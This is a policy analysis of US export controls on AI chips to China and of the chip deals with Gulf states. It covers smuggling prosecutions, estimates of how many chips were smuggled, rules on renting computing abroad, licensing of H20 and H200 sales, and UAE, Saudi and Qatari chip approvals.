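Chinese dealers can legally sell restricted chips inside China, so the hard part is getting the chips into the country. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, found that most of the dealers journalists had interviewed used shell companies abroad and simple tricks, such as labelling shipments as tea or toys.

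In December 2025, American prosecutors made public Operation Gatekeeper, which uncovered a chip-smuggling scheme. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The $160 million includes failed attempts, so it overstates the value of the chips that arrived. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of chips that reached China at 1,776, based on the plea deal.

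The largest prosecution of 2026 involves about 15 times as much money. In March, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people over $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, according to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and that brokers took most of them to China. In the indictment, they trace only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025.

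Inspections did not stop the scheme. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working dummies because the real servers had already left for China. They also have a recording from December 2025, made just before the Commerce Department was due to inspect the servers, that allegedly caught Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, helping to switch serial-number stickers using a hair dryer.

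Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to cooperate. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, who used to run the company's Taiwanese branch, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case to judge because it had a legitimate reason to buy many chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, estimates that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved that in court, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

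American officials took a long time to act against Megaspeed. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that they began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and later inspected Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had dropped its inquiry after the lawyer intervened. A week later, the Commerce and Justice departments said that the Justice Department had taken over with a criminal investigation, but they announced no charges.

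Smuggling apparently continued into 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. The accused reportedly included Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). In October, American agents arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, 2026, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*).

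### How many chips got through

The best guess in CNAS (2023) was that smugglers would bring hundreds of AI chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Its 2025 study estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The later study simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing plausible values for the unknowns. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, front companies posing as cloud providers buy large batches directly from manufacturers and send some of the chips to China.

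CNAS also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but sellers can easily exaggerate, and CNAS called the data probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at a China-focused newsletter, extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025. Epoch AI then made its own estimate by two methods. The first added up the chips in known cases of diversion, discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered cases. It gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second multiplied the likely number of dealers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined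 the two results to get 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

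The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they aren't independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used some of CNAS's assumptions about dealers, and all the estimates relied on much of the same journalism.

By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports or domestic production. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones makes the smuggled share about 35%. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate give shares of 19% and 57%. Even at 19%, smuggling added meaningfully to China's compute.

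Amodei had argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find $10 billion much harder. The servers in the Super Micro case cost roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that price Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled computing power is worth nearly $12 billion over two years, with a range of about $5 billion to $28 billion. He was partly right, since the biggest alleged schemes did come to light, but only after many of the servers had apparently reached China. But smuggling had probably not supplied the millions of chips he thought powerful AI would take, since Epoch AI's middle estimate is 466,000 actual chips, many of them faster than an H100.

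### Why seizures reveal so little

The number of smuggled chips that investigators find depends on how many there are and how hard they look. Suppose known schemes brought 130,000 H100-equivalents into China. If investigators had uncovered 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be about 160,000. If they had uncovered 25%, it would be 520,000, and if 10%, 1.3 million. Epoch AI considered this range of detection rates plausible and chose 25% as its middle value, partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, though chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

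Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The total would fall by two-fifths if Megaspeed turns out to have an innocent explanation, and the list omits an equal amount if another scheme of that size has escaped notice. Charges also come late, so schemes from 2026 may not reach court until 2027 or 2028.

Public trade records give a limited picture of chip smuggling. C4ADS searched trade data from 2023 to 2025 and found 50 suspicious shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total, or about half of one per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. C4ADS thought its findings almost certainly understated the true volume, because it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents.

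Differences between two countries' customs records can also point to smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, since exporters have a reason to lie to Malaysian customs and importers have little reason to lie to Chinese customs. But customs offices sometimes assign the same goods to different countries or categories, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

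### Renting chips in other countries

In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported the trip, citing the Wall Street Journal. Their company had done this before through a Singapore subsidiary, which signed the rental agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. When Singapore began to police AI exports more strictly, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead.

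Nobody outside the cloud industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The high figure is several times the compute inside China and should be read as a limit on what is possible. But even the low figure is about equal to Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled compute. If the low figure is right, counting only the chips inside China seriously understates the compute Chinese laboratories can use.

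American law treated buying chips very differently from renting them. The 2023 rules already covered sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May 2026. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. Even after the May guidance, legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

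The US government restricted the renting of computing abroad on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure from the 2023 chip rule. The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

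An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The same run would take about five months on 760 chips of similar speed. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and to several data centres together if they work as one system. Chinese companies could still rent more by spreading their work over unconnected sites. That would suit serving customers or running many small experiments, but not one large training run.

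Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is being unable to buy more American chips. That should worry a company that plans to expand more than one that only wants to earn money from the chips it has. Morrison Foerster also thought that some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

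Janet Egan and Lennart Heim at CNAS have argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip. But a customer that is cut off still keeps the models it has already trained, which it can carry home on a hard drive. Renting therefore gives Washington more control over how many people use a Chinese model than over whether a Chinese company can build it.

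### Tracking chips and closing the gaps

CNAS proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. The chip would use a secret key stored on it to answer a message from a trusted server nearby. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres from the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in China, which is much further away. A slow answer proves little, because the network might be congested, and a chip that does not answer may be broken, switched off or smuggled. But an inspector would know which chips to look for, and dummy servers with swapped stickers would fail the test.

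The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for advanced chips. Nvidia objected to building outside controls into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. This is a strong argument against letting anyone disable a chip remotely, but it is weaker against location checks, which don't require reading a chip's data or switching it off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built its own location software but made installing it optional, so smugglers could presumably avoid it.

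Nvidia had also said that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware, but that became much harder to defend after Hsu and Sun pleaded guilty. A better objection is that some foreign buyers may not want chips that report their location to anyone and could choose Huawei's instead, although Huawei has few to spare for now.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting directly, instead of relying on its power over future chip sales. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The act would still matter because the Commerce Department could change or withdraw the November rule without asking Congress. But officials would need to know who is renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* called for requiring cloud companies to check their customers'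 identities, as banks do.

More enforcement staff would help with both smuggling and renting. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a total budget of $191 million, about a thirteenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. CNAS urged Congress to grant the $313 million the White House requested for 2026, but Congress approved only part of the increase. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposed making inspectors' jobs easier by certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies that track each delivery.

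CNAS also wanted to pay whistleblowers a share of any fines, as American financial regulators do. This seems well suited to schemes like the one in the Super Micro case, because the people who set up dummy servers know far more about the scheme than an inspector who counts the servers. If these measures work, prosecutions will probably rise at first even if smuggling falls.

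## Chip sales to China from 2025

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then opened the way for sales of the much faster H200. Chinese companies bought far fewer of these chips than the US government would have allowed, largely because their own government discouraged the purchases.

### From the H20 to the H200

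Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rule of October 2023. It scores about 2,400 points of total processing performance, half the limit of 4,800, but it has fast memory and fast links to other chips. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the same memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or combination of the two, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks (2025). Officials said they feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They had dropped link speed as a test 18 months earlier and now brought it back for this kind of chip. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reported that the restriction also affected AMD's MI308.

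In July Nvidia announced that US officials had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Nvidia later told investors that officials expected the money but had not published any regulation requiring it. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

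President Trump went further on 8 December, a few weeks after a trade truce with China, by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would consider applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips that scored below 21,000 points and had memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X falls just under both limits, with about 20,900 points and 6,000 gigabytes a second.

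The seller had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. Its shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

Chips sent to China directly from another country still faced a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026), so an H200 made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States first. This let the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

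The next big change, in November 2026, tightened the controls again. Besides restricting rented computing, the new rule made it harder for chip factories to treat an unapproved company's design as anything but a data-centre chip, according to Morrison Foerster. This closes a route that Huawei had used to get processors from TSMC through a front company. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. That is unusual, and may mean that the Commerce Department had lost some control over chip policy.

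### Why memory speed matters

The table compares the two chips with the B300, Nvidia's best chip on the American market when the January rule took effect. The first two rows come from Nvidia's published specifications. The last two are calculations for a single user of a model with 37 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, assuming each chip runs at its top speed.

| | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
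| 8-bit operations a second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | About 4,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Time to read a 10,000-token question | 2.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Time to write a 10,000-token answer | 93 seconds | 77 seconds | 46 seconds |

A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes a question, while its memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates the answer. For each token it generates, an H20 takes about 9 milliseconds to fetch 37 gigabytes of model weights from memory, but only a quarter of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H200 therefore generates tokens only a fifth faster than the H20, even though it does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

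Serving many users at once makes arithmetic more important, because the chip can fetch the weights once for everybody. But it has to fetch each conversation's key-value cache separately, and that cache grows with every token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so its caches become large and memory remains a bottleneck. The H20 was therefore a good chip for running reasoning models, even though the 2023 rule treated it as harmless.

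Training a model takes much more arithmetic per gigabyte read from memory than running one does, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. The US government conceded more by allowing sales of the H200 than it had by allowing the H20, because Chinese laboratories could use the H200 to train models as well as run them.

### What China was allowed to buy and what it bought

| Period | What Washington allowed | What Nvidia sold to China |
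|---|---|---|
| Late January to 9 April 2025 | H20 without a licence | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| 9 April to July 2025 | H20 only with a licence | $2.5 billion of H20s left unshipped by 27 April |
| August to October 2025 | H20 with a licence and a 15% share for the government | About $50 million of H20s |
| January to mid-July 2026 | H200 with a licence and a 25% tariff | "Minimal" numbers of H200s |
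| Late July to 25 October 2026 | The same | $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200 |
| From 17 November 2026 | The same, with new limits on renting | No further shipments planned |

The figures for early 2025 come from NVIDIA (2025). The company also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, used the word "minimal" in Congress on 14 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

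The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed on 19 November that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that U.S. officials had approved more than 879,000. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and mark the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

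At $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion would have paid for 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. The true share could be slightly higher or lower, because Nvidia has not published the price or the mix of models, and the approvals include AMD's chips.

### Why Beijing turned the chips away

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking or disabling it. Nvidia said it did not. But members of Congress had recently proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on chips, so Beijing had some reason to worry about future chips.

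Officials then pressed large companies to justify buying H20s instead of Chinese chips. In September they reportedly told the companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and that autumn customs officers began inspecting chip shipments more strictly. In January 2026, in the same week as the American rule on the H200, Chinese customs reportedly told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

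Beijing eased its import restrictions slightly in the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the first H200s had gone to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company is thought to have had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Few places would satisfy both governments, because the January rule still presumed denial for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, Malaysia. Hong Kong would, because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

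Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would explain why Beijing let in some H200s but not many. A limited supply helps the best laboratories train their models, while everyone else still has to buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

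Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese restrictions, the new American rule and pressure from Congress could each have contributed.

### The case for selling

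Huang and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, made the main case for selling. They argued that a ban would give Huawei the whole Chinese market, along with the money and experience to make better chips. If Nvidia could compete there with less advanced chips, Chinese developers would keep writing software for American hardware. Nvidia could spend the revenue on research, and the most advanced chips would stay with American customers. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Kessler argued similarly in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

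The sales were too small to do much for American research. In the quarter when the government restricted the H20, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion worth if it could have filled every order. Its best quarter for licensed chips in 2026 brought in $2.4 billion, about a third of that, and a 25% tariff on those sales comes to $600 million.

Chinese developers did still depend on Nvidia, whose chips they preferred for training. But in April 2025 Washington had shown that it could stop billions of dollars of orders overnight. That power makes dependence useful as leverage, but it also weakens the hope of keeping China dependent, because it gives Beijing a good reason to end the dependence as soon as it can. Huang could have offered Chinese customers a steady supply only if the government had given up the threat.

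Sacks himself acknowledged that China was "rejecting" the H200 and had outfoxed the American strategy, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

Huawei's growth is harder to interpret. It shipped 86% more AI chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while almost no H200s were reaching China. Sacks and Huang could reasonably say that they had predicted this for a market without Nvidia. However, Huawei's output depended on how much memory it could get and how many working processors SMIC could make. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Sacks and Huang's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories overcame these limits, because Huawei would then have to compete for customers.

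### The case against selling

Opponents argued that the United States was selling its main advantage. At a hearing in January 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill on licences for such chips (Roll Call, 2026). Sacks opposed the bill because he thought it would limit the president's freedom to act. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

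In January 2026, Amodei objected that the sales were like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison makes sense if powerful AI would give a country the kind of military advantage that he and Aschenbrenner expected. But the danger depends on how many chips China gets. A few thousand H200s would make little difference to it, while a few nuclear weapons can transform a weak country's position.

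China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. By a rough estimate, if all 879,000 approved chips had been H200s and had arrived, China's stock would have grown by almost half, and a tenfold American advantage would have shrunk to about sevenfold. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, as in the earlier calculation, this would have shortened China's expected lag from about eight months to just under seven. Delivering all 3.4 million requested chips would have cut the lag to about four and a half months.

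These are upper estimates, because American companies were adding chips much faster than China and their advantage would soon have widened again. They still suggest that the opponents were right to worry about the requests, though perhaps less so about the approvals. The roughly 90,000 chips Nvidia apparently delivered would shorten the lag by less than a week.

Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in April 2026 that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. They had just heard a classified briefing from the CIA, the NSA and two government departments, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). Outsiders can't assess the classified evidence, and Mast was already campaigning for tighter controls.

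### Whose policy kept the chips out

In 2024 and early 2025, supporters of the democratic-lead strategy assumed that Washington would try to keep the best chips out of China. Amodei's forecast was conditional on the government enforcing its export controls well. By January 2026 the government was inviting applications to sell a chip it had previously banned, so that condition no longer held. Later events can't show whether strict controls would have kept China further behind.

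The argument for selling was not tested either. Sacks and Huang expected Nvidia to win Chinese customers from Huawei, but Beijing never let Nvidia compete freely. Huawei's growth under these conditions is weak evidence of what would have happened if Chinese companies could have bought as many H200s as they wanted.

Licensed H200 sales can't explain why the best Chinese model was only four or five months behind in the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, two days after Kessler told Congress that hardly any H200s had reached China. Smuggled chips, rented chips and the H20s that companies bought before April 2025 could still explain it. The H200s that arrived later in 2026 will matter mainly for models that come out in 2027.

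If the lag does grow in 2027, American controls will be only part of the reason. For more than a year after April 2025, China legally imported few advanced Nvidia chips, much as it would have under a strict ban. This was the US government's decision for the first few months, and mostly the Chinese government's after that.

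## The coalition and the Gulf chip deals

Amodei's entente strategy was to deny chips to China and to share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Advanced chips are among the most valuable benefits the United States can offer. The US government first tried to decide who could buy them, and on what terms, with a single rule for the whole world, then negotiated with one country at a time.

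### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the chip controls to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers (law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and partners | No limit |
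| 2 | Every country not in tier 1 or tier 3 | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Closed, apart from rare licences |

Two exemptions made the caps looser than they look. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A company based in a tier 2 country could also buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict standards for data, staff and supply-chain security. Those chips did not count towards the cap either, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

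American cloud companies faced a different limit. An approved company from a tier 1 country could place at most 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one tier 2 country. The aim was to let these companies sell their services everywhere while "keeping frontier training at home".

The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced *closed-weight* models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies needed permission to transfer these weights to buyers the United States did not trust, and had to protect any copies they stored abroad. Anyone could still publish an open-weight model. The rule applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold officials could adjust, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA's database of AI laws. Officials would soon have needed to adjust it, since by Kaplan's account the original threshold would have missed most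 of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The agreements that doubled a country's chip cap were the closest the United States came to the incentive Amodei proposed, because they gave governments more chips for joining. The White House spoke of building "shared values" about AI, but the terms it listed concerned export controls, clean energy and technology security, not free elections or limits on surveillance.

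Many allies were unhappy about being in tier 2. NATO has 32 members and the European Union 27, so the tier 1 list of 18 countries had to leave out many of them. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same tier as Saudi Arabia. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted sales to some EU member states but not others. Tier 2 allies could still get plenty of chips, but unlike tier 1 countries, they had to ask for permission.

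### Why it went and what replaced it

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for trusted countries.

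A replacement was slow to arrive. Meanwhile, the rule remained in the regulations, and companies had to judge how much of it still mattered. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office in November 2025 whether the announcement counted as a rule that Congress could review.

The Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement in February 2026 that was in some ways harder on allies than the Biden rule had been. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported that even close allies would have had to invest in American data centres before they could buy large numbers of chips. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have had easier treatment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Bloomberg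 Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) cited an official who said discussions had been only preliminary.

The Diffusion Rule formally ended in November 2026, with the same rule that restricted rented computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and restored the earlier licence requirements for selected groups of countries. For 18 months, then, the United States had no general policy on sharing chips with friendly countries. Instead it made deals, the largest of them with Gulf monarchies.

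### What the Gulf states were promised

Two days after dropping the Diffusion Rule, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest outside the United States. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster named after the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank run in the United States.

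Under the Diffusion Rule, filling all 5 gigawatts of the campus would have been very difficult, even though several companies could have shared the site and G42 could have applied for up to 320,000 chips in its own name. The rule's 7% limit meant that an American company would have needed about 14 gigawatts worldwide to run one gigawatt in the UAE.

The first large approvals were much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 8-bit precision, that many chips are about as fast as 80,000 H100s, a total above the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a country but below the doubled cap. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 35,000 need about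 70 megawatts, or about a third of the first 200 megawatts planned for Stargate UAE.

The UAE soon got much better terms. On 10 July 2026 the US government let the UAE's government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reported that the official notice cited the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the change as a reward for military help.

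Qatar's allowance came later and covers up to 300,000 chips through 2028, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips*, a December 2026 blog post by the technology company iFynx. Two-thirds would go to data centres run by American companies and the rest to Qai, a Qatari AI company.

| Country | Plan | American permission | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, then no licence needed from July 2026 | First 200 megawatts still expected by the end of the year |
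| Saudi Arabia | Over 6 gigawatts for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Humain was raising money and said building was on schedule |
| Qatar | Data centres for Qai and American companies | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Some terms still unpublished |

Much less had been built than announced. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as expected that year. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus. Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to the Saudi newspaper article *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026). Neither the Gulf governments nor the United States appears to have published a count of the chips delivered, so the approvals are weak evidence of how much computing power the region has.

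### The conditions

The UAE made two kinds of promise, one of them about security. It agreed to prevent the diversion of chips and to work with the United States on checking customers' identities, and only American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the campus's computing. The November 2025 approvals also required G42 and Humain to meet security and reporting standards, although the Commerce Department gave no details in its announcement.

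The other promise was political. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). This is better evidence for the entente strategy than anything in the Diffusion Rule, because a country that had worked with both sides agreed to give up one of them to get American technology.

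It is harder to say how well the US government can enforce these promises. When shipments need a licence, officials can refuse the next one if the last was diverted. After July 2026 they would have to withdraw the UAE's special treatment instead, a much bigger diplomatic step against a wartime partner.

### Two judgements of the Gulf deals

Supporters think the deals draw undecided countries to the American side. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) that clear security standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese alternatives. The UAE's location also helps, since nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of it and American companies could serve them quickly from there. Because Huawei has few chips to spare, a country that wants a very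 large data centre soon has little choice but to deal with the United States.

That shortage also weakens the argument. If China could not have supplied the Gulf states, the United States could have asked for more in return, or sold fewer chips, without losing those states to Huawei. The case for generous terms gets stronger only as China's factories catch up.

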